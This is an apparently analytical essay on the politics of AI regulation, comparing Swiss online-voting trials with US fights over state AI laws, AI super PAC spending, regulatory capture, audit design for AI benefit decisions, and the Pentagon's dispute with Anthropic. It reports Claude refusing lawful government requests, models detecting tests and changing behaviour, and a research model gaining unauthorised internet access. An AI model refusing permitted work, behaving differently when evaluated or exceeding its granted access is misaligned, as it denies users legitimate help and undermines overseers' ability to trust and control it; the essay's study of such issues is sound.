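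Cantons are nevertheless opening the trials to more residents. Five cantons used the system on November 29, 2026. Neuchâtel, which had stopped in 2019, started again that day with 19,115 registered voters. In Graubünden, 18.4% of all votes arrived online, and from February 2027 about 66% of the canton's voters will live in places that offer online voting. The canton still appears to be within the 30% cap, because people must register first and only 10,595 had done so. Thurgau plans to add municipalities, probably from 2027, and Lucerne will open its trials to about a quarter of its voters in 2028. Inside IT's *Genf will E-Voting-Versuche wieder aufnehmen* (2026) reported that Geneva's parliament had voted 78 to 8 to resume trials, this time with Swiss Post's system, and that only the Swiss People's Party had objected.

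Swiss Post is now the cantons' only supplier, although the telecoms company Swisscom will run part of the infrastructure from 2028, according to Inside IT's *E-Voting* (2026). Every canton that joins adds officials who have built their procedures around the system and voters who would miss it. Pierson's account of increasing returns suggests that refusing a licence will become politically harder with each new canton, even if the law stays the same. In 2025 the Federal Council renewed the licences for Basel-Stadt, St Gallen, Graubünden and Thurgau. They expire after the vote of June 6, 2027, when Geneva hopes to start using the system.

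## AI companies' campaign over their own regulation

American AI companies need no federal permission to train or release a model, whereas Swiss cantons need it to offer online voting. In 2025 and 2026 the companies spent heavily to influence whether that would change. Some of their owners and executives wanted Congress to override the states' AI laws, while others paid to elect candidates who promised stricter rules. A coalition may be forming to protect AI from oversight, but its most likely members have spent much of their money opposing one another.

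Worries about the industry's influence predate the campaign money. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) about how companies might capture American AI regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials discuss, and 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned how companies manage what outsiders know. The experts mostly feared weak regulation or none. The interviews are good evidence of what informed people suspected in 2024, but they cannot show that the companies' influence changed any policy.

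Lobbying has grown since then. According to disclosure filings, OpenAI spent about $1.8 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and $3 million in 2025, while Anthropic spent about $0.7 million and $3.1 million. Meta, which also lobbies on many issues other than AI, spent about $26 million in 2025.

### The fight over state laws

Congress has not passed a law on the safety of advanced AI, so states have written their own. In 2025 California and New York passed laws that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Developers could reasonably prefer one national rule to fifty different ones, but the effect on oversight depends on whether Congress would replace the state laws with something about as strong or override them without a replacement.

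The first attempt to block state AI laws offered very little in exchange. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision 99 to 1. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were looking for another way to block enforcement that November. That effort also failed.

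President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. A president can't cancel a state law by order, but his executive order of December 11, 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

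The order also involved the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. The order's rationale was that a company made by a state to alter a model's truthful answers would be deceiving its customers, which federal law already forbids. In July 2026 the commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement based on this argument, under which federal law would override parts of an act like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to override state laws.

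Colorado replaced its AI law before any judge had ruled on the lawsuits against it. The original 2024 act required companies to guard against discrimination when they used AI for decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. A privacy group said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis had expressed doubts about the original act when he signed it, and legislators had already postponed it.

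The 2025 attempts to take AI policy away from state legislatures were functional entrenchment in Levinson and Sachs's sense. They would have left AI policy to a federal government that wanted what the White House later called a "minimally burdensome national standard".

In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed freezing state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for twice-yearly audits of the largest developers. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The pair's next bill, the FRONTIER Act, was narrower and would have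 stopped states from adding new duties for developers in certain areas, such as audits and incident reports. On November 19, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan said the national rules should be a floor, so that stronger state laws would survive.

In eighteen months, the leading proposal went from a ten-year ban to a national minimum. As of early December 2026, none of the proposals is law, and no court has accepted the administration's theories. A national minimum would create a new dispute over who decides whether a state law is stronger than the federal one.

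### Two networks of donors

Most of the campaign money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The best-known network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's purpose as blocking state AI rules and punishing the legislators who push them.

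Its founders copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz had also funded. In 2024 Fairshake spent $40 million to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. The Argument explains that such defeats probably also made many other candidates hesitate to propose rules for the industry, so such a super PAC can influence legislators without spending money on their races.

On the other side, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants binding rules for the most advanced developers. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers also gave to super PACs in the same network. Public First and Leading the Future each run one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, campaign against politicians they consider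 too close to the industry. Guardrails Alliance takes money from AI workers and from unions of teachers and professors.

Gage puts total spending by AI super PACs at $72.3 million, while another tracker, used by Sataua, puts it at $79 million. By Gage's count, the groups that want stronger rules spent $44.4 million, about 60% more than the $27.9 million spent by the side that wants lighter ones. This was largely because one of the AI companies funded the groups asking for regulation. Olson's theory would lead us to expect the reverse, with the companies outspending a public that has little reason to organise.

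Some of this money is hard to trace. Sledge's Intercept analysis, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to a summary of the analysis in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

The most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher had co-sponsored the same law, and Fortune (2026) reported that he promised to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation.

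Leading the Future's attacks may even have helped Bores. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the pro-regulation group Encode AI, as saying that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks began. Calvin has an interest in saying so, but Bores finished close behind the winner, and Bores also thought the money had drawn attention to AI.

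### How the candidates did in November

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. The table covers the better-known close races in which either network backed someone.

| Candidate | Race | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham (R) | South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future | Lost |
| Aaron Flint (R) | Montana, 1st district | Leading the Future | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout (R) | North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future | Lost |
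| Jared Moskowitz (D) | Florida, 25th district | Leading the Future | Won |
| Scott Singer (R) | Florida, 25th district | Public First | Lost |
| Carlos De La Cruz (R) | Texas, 35th district | Public First | Lost |
| Alex Mealer (R) | Texas, 9th district | Public First | Lost |
| Rhett Marques (R) | Alabama, 2nd district | Public First | Lost |
| Pete Ricketts (R) | Nebraska, Senate | Public First | Won |
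| Manny Rutinel (D) | Colorado, 8th district | Public First | Won |
| Brian Poindexter (D) | Ohio, 7th district | Public First | Won |
| Bob Brooks (D) | Pennsylvania, 7th district | Public First | Won |

A guess that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for eleven of these twelve results, while a guess that Public First's candidates would win and Leading the Future's would lose would have been right for only seven. The results were bad for Leading the Future, but they are weak evidence that voters were choosing between the two networks' views of AI.

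The same caution applies to the smaller groups. Gage credits Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together with a perfect record because all eleven of their targets lost, but most of the targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Both groups also count the defeat of Ohio senator Jon Husted, so the eleven losses involve only ten politicians.

The South Carolina race came closest to being a vote on AI. Leading the Future's Republican committee and an allied committee that promotes data centers spent $4.8 million supporting Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points in a strongly Republican state. The nickname may have helped, but Andrews also benefited from the national swing.

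Super PACs can make their records look better by spending on candidates who are certain to win. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive races. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. Spending on safe seats can still earn a legislator's goodwill, which a success rate does not measure.

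Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent and says it is preparing for 2028. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Democratic candidates had meanwhile found it useful to attack the industry. In *The AI Election* (2026), the campaign group Tech Oversight counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which they did so in advertisements, and cited estimates that the advertisements cost $60 million. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that more people named corruption or the cost of living, and they call AI's effect on the results unclear.

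### Who has acted together

Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans have clearly acted together, since they funded the same committees. Federal officials who want fast growth in AI pursued the same goal through the executive order, and the Justice Department and xAI challenged the same Colorado law. It is less clear whether the officials acted for the donors or because they already agreed with them.

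Tech Oversight points out that technology companies gave seven-figure sums to Trump's inauguration and became the main funders of his White House ballroom, and that his administration later dropped investigations into them. Fortune reports that OpenAI hired former Army secretary Dan Driscoll two months after he resigned from the Pentagon. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, neither the gifts nor the hiring proves regulatory capture.

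Chip makers and data-center builders sell more when AI companies grow quickly, so they share those companies' interest in light rules. But they do not always want the same rules as their customers. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has publicly argued with Anthropic over limits on chip sales to China.

Business customers could become the most important members of a coalition against regulation. Diebold's customers defended its touchscreens because they had bought them and organised elections around them. A company that has rebuilt its work around one developer's model would also lose a lot if a regulator withdrew that model. Business associations such as the US Chamber of Commerce supported the 2025 ban on state laws, but there is little sign so far of customers organising to protect a particular model. AI companies also have no obvious equivalent of the blind voters' organisations,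 which gave paperless machines a defence unrelated to profit.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In November 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed binding rules for the most advanced developers, Anthropic among them. They would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training. A developer would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

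Sacks's charge is closer to Stigler's original argument, that an industry will ask for regulation that suits it, than to regulatory capture in the strict sense, because the regulator does not exist yet. That is a serious possibility. Suppose the tests and paperwork cost every developer $50 million a year. A company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half. A government power to block training could help the leading companies even more, as the Civil Aeronautics Board's power over new airlines helped the established ones.

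None of this requires bad faith. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, note that capture often works through expertise, because officials come to rely on companies that know more than they do. The Dutch interior ministry relied on TNO in this way. Dickinson expects the largest technology companies to shape any rules written specially for AI, and warns that early rules can lock in early designs. He would rather have courts apply old, general laws on fraud and injury, although these mostly work after somebody has been harmed.

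Exempting small companies, the obvious remedy, is difficult. Many proposals apply only to models above a certain size or cost. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) objects that the technology advances so quickly that a threshold set for today's leading companies will soon cover much smaller ones. Some older thresholds also missed new models that were clearly among the most advanced. Ball therefore prefers rules for companies to rules for models.

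Large companies can also gain from having no rules. They save the cost of compliance, and they can keep failures to themselves unless someone makes them report incidents. Even without rules, their lead may grow through contracts for computing power and customers who would find it expensive to leave, a process Pierson calls increasing returns. A federal law that cancelled state rules without replacing them would itself give these companies a legal privilege.

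Since both stories are plausible, it helps to say what would count for each.

| What to look at | Strict rules protect large firms if | A lack of rules protects them if |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | Small developers pay about as much as the leaders | People who are harmed bear the cost and developers do not |
| What companies ask for | They support duties they already meet and oppose those that would change their plans | They praise a national standard but oppose each specific one |
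| New competitors | Fewer appear than in similar countries without the rules | The same few firms stay ahead with no rules to explain it |
| Information | Companies help write the tests, and outsiders cannot see them | Nobody outside learns of serious failures |

Parts of Amodei's plan would work against Anthropic's interests. The waiting period would bind whichever company had the strongest model, which might well be Anthropic. This counts against the simplest version of Sacks's charge. But the effect would depend on the details of the final law. The rule would preserve the leaders' advantage if companies that were catching up also had to wait, and would help those companies if they did not. Amodei also opposes a general pause, which would hurt Anthropic's business much more.

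His rivals' behaviour is ambiguous too. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Agreement among the largest firms could be a sign of a cartel, but it could also mean that the danger is real and no company wants to slow down alone.

Leading the Future says it wants a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". That would be easier to believe if it campaigned for a particular bill with binding duties. Instead, it spent heavily against Bores, who co-wrote one of the few binding AI safety laws in the country. Its supporters reply that regulation entrenches incumbents. That is a fair argument when investors in start-ups make it, but it is odd coming from the president of OpenAI, one of the largest incumbent suppliers.

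The evidence so far fits the second story somewhat better, because the attempts to remove state laws happened, while the strict federal rules are still proposals. That could change if Congress adopts such rules.

### Employees, investigators and local voters

Some employees of AI companies have openly opposed the industry's resistance to limits, even though their pay depends on its growth. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. The signers were a small part of the industry's workforce, and they asked for tools rather than a binding limit. Some employees have gone further by donating their own money. Gage lists OpenAI staff among the donors to Dream NYC, an ally of Public First, and these donations put them on the opposite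 side from OpenAI's president.

Regulators have also investigated the companies. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The commission is using its general power over unfair and deceptive practices, which comes from the kind of old, broad law that Dickinson recommends.

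The same commission had proposed in July to help override state AI laws. It sided with the industry on that question but investigated two of the industry's leading companies on another, so it does not look like a captured agency. The inquiry could still end without published findings, however, and it will be better evidence of whether the industry has captured the commission once the commission has either reported what it found or dropped the matter.

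The industry's clearest defeat came in local votes on the data centers that AI companies need. On November 3, voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states, with Harwood, North Dakota, the only exception. Voters in Edgewater, Florida, put a ban into the city's charter, and voters in Perry, Ohio, set financial and operating conditions for large companies that want tax breaks, according to a Semafor report quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). A ban in a charter is formal entrenchment, because a later council that wants a data center will have to change the charter first.

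Olson's theory can explain why people who ignored most AI policy organised over data centers. The harm from a badly regulated model is spread across many people and is hard to see, while the neighbours of a data center worry about their own electricity bills, water and air. They are a fairly small group with a lot at stake, and supporting a ballot measure takes little more than a vote. The count probably overstates national opposition, because these measures reached the ballot mostly in places where opponents were already organised.

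The votes also give towns power over only one part of the technology. A council can refuse a building permit, but it cannot inspect a model or stop anyone from using it. A company that loses in Ohio can look for a site in another state and run the same models there.

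## Which audit and removal rules carry over to AI

A town can refuse a data center, but the agencies that use AI have more say over what the AI does. American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 as high-impact (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*).

The safeguards that worked in elections have equivalents for AI systems, though none fits perfectly. Auditors can check a ballot count against the paper ballots, but many official decisions have no correct answer to check against. Elections are also occasional, while an agency may use a model every minute of the working day, and other agencies may use the same model for thousands of unrelated jobs.

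| Safeguard in elections | Equivalent for AI | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent record | Original documents, plus a log that an outsider holds | The documents may support more than one decision |
| Outside inspection | Access to the model, its tests and its past decisions | Nobody can read a large model line by line, as auditors read Venezuela's voting software |
| Separation of operator and judge | An inspector or tribunal that chooses which decisions to check | The inspector may rely on AI from the same supplier |
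| Staged adoption | A cap on the share of cases that AI decides | The supplier may change the model between stages |
| Maintained substitute | Trained staff or a second supplier | Pencils keep for years in a cupboard, but skills fade |
| Power to stop | Authority to suspend one use of a model | Work keeps arriving, with no gap between elections in which to change systems |

How much an inspector can learn depends on the system. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, starting with COMPAS, a statistical tool that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Anyone with statistical training could assess COMPAS if its maker did not keep the method secret, so a disclosure rule would solve much of the problem. Rost argues that even full access to the weights (the numbers that training produces) and the training logs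 is not enough to assess the most advanced models. Recent models can also detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour, so good results before release are weaker evidence than they seem.

Rost gives the highest marks for accountability to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI by early 2025. The FDA neither makes the devices nor treats patients with them, and it can order recalls or withdraw a device's authorisation. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one person's judgement, but the FDA's separation from the companies it regulates is clearly an advantage. But most of these devices do one narrow job that reviewers can test, and none of them used generative AI. A test showing that a general-purpose model reads X-rays well reveals little about how it handles disability claims, and poor performance on claims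 is no reason to stop radiologists using it. It makes more sense for regulators to approve and suspend such a model separately for each use.

Regulators also tend to act late. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that rules borrowed from the regulation of products or online platforms mostly apply once an AI system is in use, after its developers have made design choices that are hard to undo. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, and it makes the checks on everyday use more important.

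### An agency that decides benefit claims

Suppose a state agency receives 10,000 disability claims a week. It used to employ 400 caseworkers, who each decided 25 a week. Now a language model reads the files and approves or refuses most claims by itself.

The claimant's own file, with its medical reports and payslips, is the closest equivalent to a paper ballot because the model did not produce it. The agency should keep the originals and log, for every claim, which documents the model received, the model's exact version and instructions, the decision, and the name of any official who changed it. An outside auditor should get a copy of the log at once, so that nobody can alter a record after learning that the auditor will check it. Any explanation the model writes is no more independent than a second copy of the votes in a paperless machine's memory, because it comes from the same software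 as the decision.

Caputo proposes a "Model and System Dossier" that would record each system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. The dossier would help a court understand the system, but a claimant challenging a refusal also needs the record of that decision.

Each week the auditor draws 200 claims at random. Two caseworkers decide each claim separately from the original file, without seeing the model's answer, because people who have seen an answer tend to agree with it. There is no answer key, so the caseworkers' rate of disagreement with each other serves as the baseline. If they disagree with each other on 12% of claims and the model disagrees with them on 14%, the model is about as consistent with them as they are with each other. If the model disagrees with them on 30%, something is probably wrong.

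The model and the caseworkers can agree on an unfair decision. A model trained on the agency's old decisions may repeat the agency's mistakes, and caseworkers may make the same ones. An appeals tribunal should therefore decide some of the sampled claims afresh, including some on which the model and the caseworkers agreed.

An average can also hide a serious fault. Suppose 1% of claimants have a rare illness and the model wrongly refuses them all. That is 100 people a week, but only about two would be in the sample. The auditor should therefore draw extra claims from refusals and unusual conditions. Waiting for appeals would not be enough, because many people never appeal, and hardly anyone complains about a payment they should not have received.

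Colorado can finish its audit before it certifies a result, but someone whose claim the agency refuses on Monday may be unable to pay the rent on Friday. Weekly checks also create a statistical problem. If a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm is repeated for 52 weeks, it has a 93% chance of producing at least one. A running calculation like the one behind Colorado's risk-limiting audits would avoid this. If the alarm is real, the agency should stop automatic refusals, send those claims to caseworkers, and use the log to reopen refusals made since the last satisfactory check. It could let approvals continue in the meantime, since an overpayment is usually easier to correct than an eviction.

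Suppliers update their models often, and an update can change who gets benefits without any change in the law. Caputo suggests that an update that effectively amends the rule should go through a new official procedure. To check whether an update does this, the agency could run the old and new versions on 2,000 past claims. If 60 outcomes changed, people would read those 60 files before the new version decided anything. The contract would have to let the agency keep the old version until that review was finished.

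Caputo also wants courts to defer to agencies that have audited their AI to a set standard, which would give agencies a good reason to do the audits. But judges should ask whether the audit covered actual decisions or only the model, because certification can miss problems, as it did with the Dutch ministry's voting machines.

The audit, in which two people decide each of 200 claims a week, needs only 16 caseworkers. The agency needs far more to be able to switch the system off. If it has cut its staff to 100, they can decide 2,500 claims a week. Without the model, the backlog would grow by 7,500 claims a week, to almost 100,000 in three months, so no minister would switch the model off, even if the law allowed it.

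The agency could instead keep 200 caseworkers and give them a randomly chosen half of all claims. It would lose a third of the staff savings, but a fault in the model could harm only half as many people, much as Switzerland's caps limit the damage from a failure in online voting. The caseworkers would keep their skills, and random assignment would let the agency compare their decisions fairly with the model's. The agency would still need a reserve of former caseworkers for a complete shutdown, and should rehearse one occasionally. Caputo points out that the federal government has been cutting its expert staff while telling agencies to adopt AI faster, which makes such a reserve harder to maintain.

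### A model of what a new government inherits

These checks assume the agency wants to decide claims honestly. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) examines what happens when a government builds an AI system in good faith and a worse government takes it over.

Peterson's formal model has three stages. First, laws and long-term investment fix the safeguards. Next, a government under pressure to save money chooses scale (*x*), which is how many decisions to route through AI, and codification (*s*), which is how far to standardise the checks on them. Finally, a democratic or autocratic successor takes office. The law clearly permits some actions, clearly forbids others, and leaves a disputed area between them. A review procedure either passes an action or flags it.

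An autocratic successor can break the rules openly, though this becomes harder as the checks improve. It can also search the disputed area for a harmful policy that passes them. For example, if it wants to cut benefits in districts that voted against it, its officials can draft a new requirement for proof of address and, when the review flags it, reword it until it passes. Standardised checks make this easier because what the officials learn from one attempt still holds for the next. In the old agency, they would have needed hundreds of caseworkers to go along, and any of them might have refused or told a journalist.

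Peterson gives the chance that such a search succeeds as

*p* = 1 − exp(−(μ₀ + η*xs*)).

Here μ₀ is the danger even without the AI system, and η measures how easily insiders can exploit the system, which depends on the safeguards. Scale and codification multiply each other, so standard checks matter little in a small pilot and a great deal in a national system. If open abuse succeeds with probability *F₀*, the chance that at least one kind of abuse succeeds is 1 − (1 − *F₀*)(1 − *p*).

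The following invented numbers fit the formula, with μ₀ set to zero and the scale held fixed.

| Codification | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse that passes review succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Half | 10% | 20% | 28% |
| Full | 5% | 36% | 39% |

The first round of rules stops most blatant abuse and makes everyone safer. The second round has little left to stop, but it makes the review more predictable for insiders, so the total danger rises.

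The argument is compatible with keeping records. Peterson separates auditability, which helps outsiders see what happened, from standardisation, which helps insiders predict what will pass. In the model, auditability only lowers the danger and standardisation only raises it, but reforms usually bring both. Colorado publishes every rule of its audit without weakening it, because nobody can predict which ballots the dice will pick. The benefits agency could make its checks similarly unpredictable by having randomly chosen people re-decide randomly chosen claims.

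Limiting the number of attempts helps as well. If each draft has a 1% chance of passing review and lasting long enough to do harm, the chance that at least one does so is 63% with 100 drafts and about 10% with ten. Peterson also recommends separating the people who review a policy from those who carry it out, and giving courts or tribunals the means to reverse a harmful decision quickly.

AI use is hard to unwind partly because growth forces standardisation. If staff can review 1,000 claims a week, they can look at one in ten when the system handles 10,000, but only one in forty when it handles 40,000. The agency has to settle the rest with fixed thresholds. A budget crisis may push an agency into this position, and the system remains when the crisis is over. A later democratic government will repair it only until the next repair no longer seems worthwhile, which may leave the danger higher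 than anyone would have accepted at the start. Pierson's account of increasing returns explains why a government might not abandon the system at all. Peterson adds that a government that sincerely wants to abandon it may stop halfway.

This argument is theoretical and has not been tested against data. The danger rises only if open abuse is already mostly under control and the disputed area stays large. Peterson accepts that the effect can disappear if clearer rules shrink that area fast enough. Official procedures can also be exploited without AI. But the basic formula may understate one danger, because agencies often share software and review routines, so a trick that works in one agency may work in others.

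### The Pentagon's removal of Anthropic

An agency also depends on whoever built its model. An unelected supplier has some power over public decisions if it can change the model, withdraw it or train it to refuse certain tasks. Jan Groenendaal tried to use that kind of power in 2006, when he threatened to stop cooperating before a Dutch election. In 2026 the Pentagon said it could not trust Anthropic, whose Claude models American defense and intelligence agencies had used since 2024.

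In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also reports that in February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he had many others to choose from, yet threatened either to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or to use emergency production powers to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

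On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic complained that it had to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while other contractors could not use it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

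Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier but had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the government. She also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond beforehand. The government first argued that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery, then backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The concession helps Anthropic, but it also raises concerns about the Pentagon's other suppliers, whose models are just as hard to inspect.

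Lin made an earlier injunction permanent, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The ruling did not cover the designation under the second law. A week later, a Pentagon official said Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also found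 that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's opinions.

The majority's worry is reasonable. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues for the America First Policy Institute that a military cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system. That is a good argument for ending a contract, but a much weaker one for stopping a contractor from using Claude in work unrelated to the military, as Hegseth's original order did.

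In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic says the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but such punishment would also harm oversight, because a supplier that fears it has a reason not to tell customers what its model does badly. A benefits agency that removes a supplier should therefore record which requirement the supplier failed to meet, hear its reply, and end only the use in question.

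A supplier's restrictions can also be a safeguard. In Peterson's account, officials who refuse or leak can frustrate a government that wants to misuse an agency, and automation removes some of those officials. A company that will not allow mass surveillance restores some of that resistance. But a company can be mistaken, or change its mind for a large enough contract, so such a limit would be safer in a law passed by Congress.

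On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would agree to, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In August, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026) predicted that the government would appeal Lin's ruling too.

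### Who could order a developer to stop

The Pentagon could stop its own use of Claude and restrict its contractors, but it has no general power over what AI developers build or release. Three proposals in Congress would give the government such power. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by early December.

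Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer could not release an advanced model until officials approved it, as with Swiss online voting. This is a strong safeguard against a careless developer, but it would also give a slow or captured regulator the most opportunity to protect established companies. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a regulator that blocked a model under it might struggle to show a judge what the developer had done wrong.

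The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would offer the best access because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might notice problems that a short test before release would miss. The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, a long time in this industry.

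A regulator with any of these powers would hesitate to block a model that hospitals and benefits agencies could not do without. Its threat to block the model is more credible when those users keep a substitute ready.

Stopping the software itself can be quick. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI described a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

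The pause is good evidence that a developer can stop expensive work when something goes wrong. But the 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. OpenAI both runs the models and decides when to halt them, much as Brazil's electoral court runs the voting machines and judges complaints about them. An outside inspector with the right to give the order would make the system more trustworthy, but could not help the 10,000 people whose benefit claims would still arrive that week.
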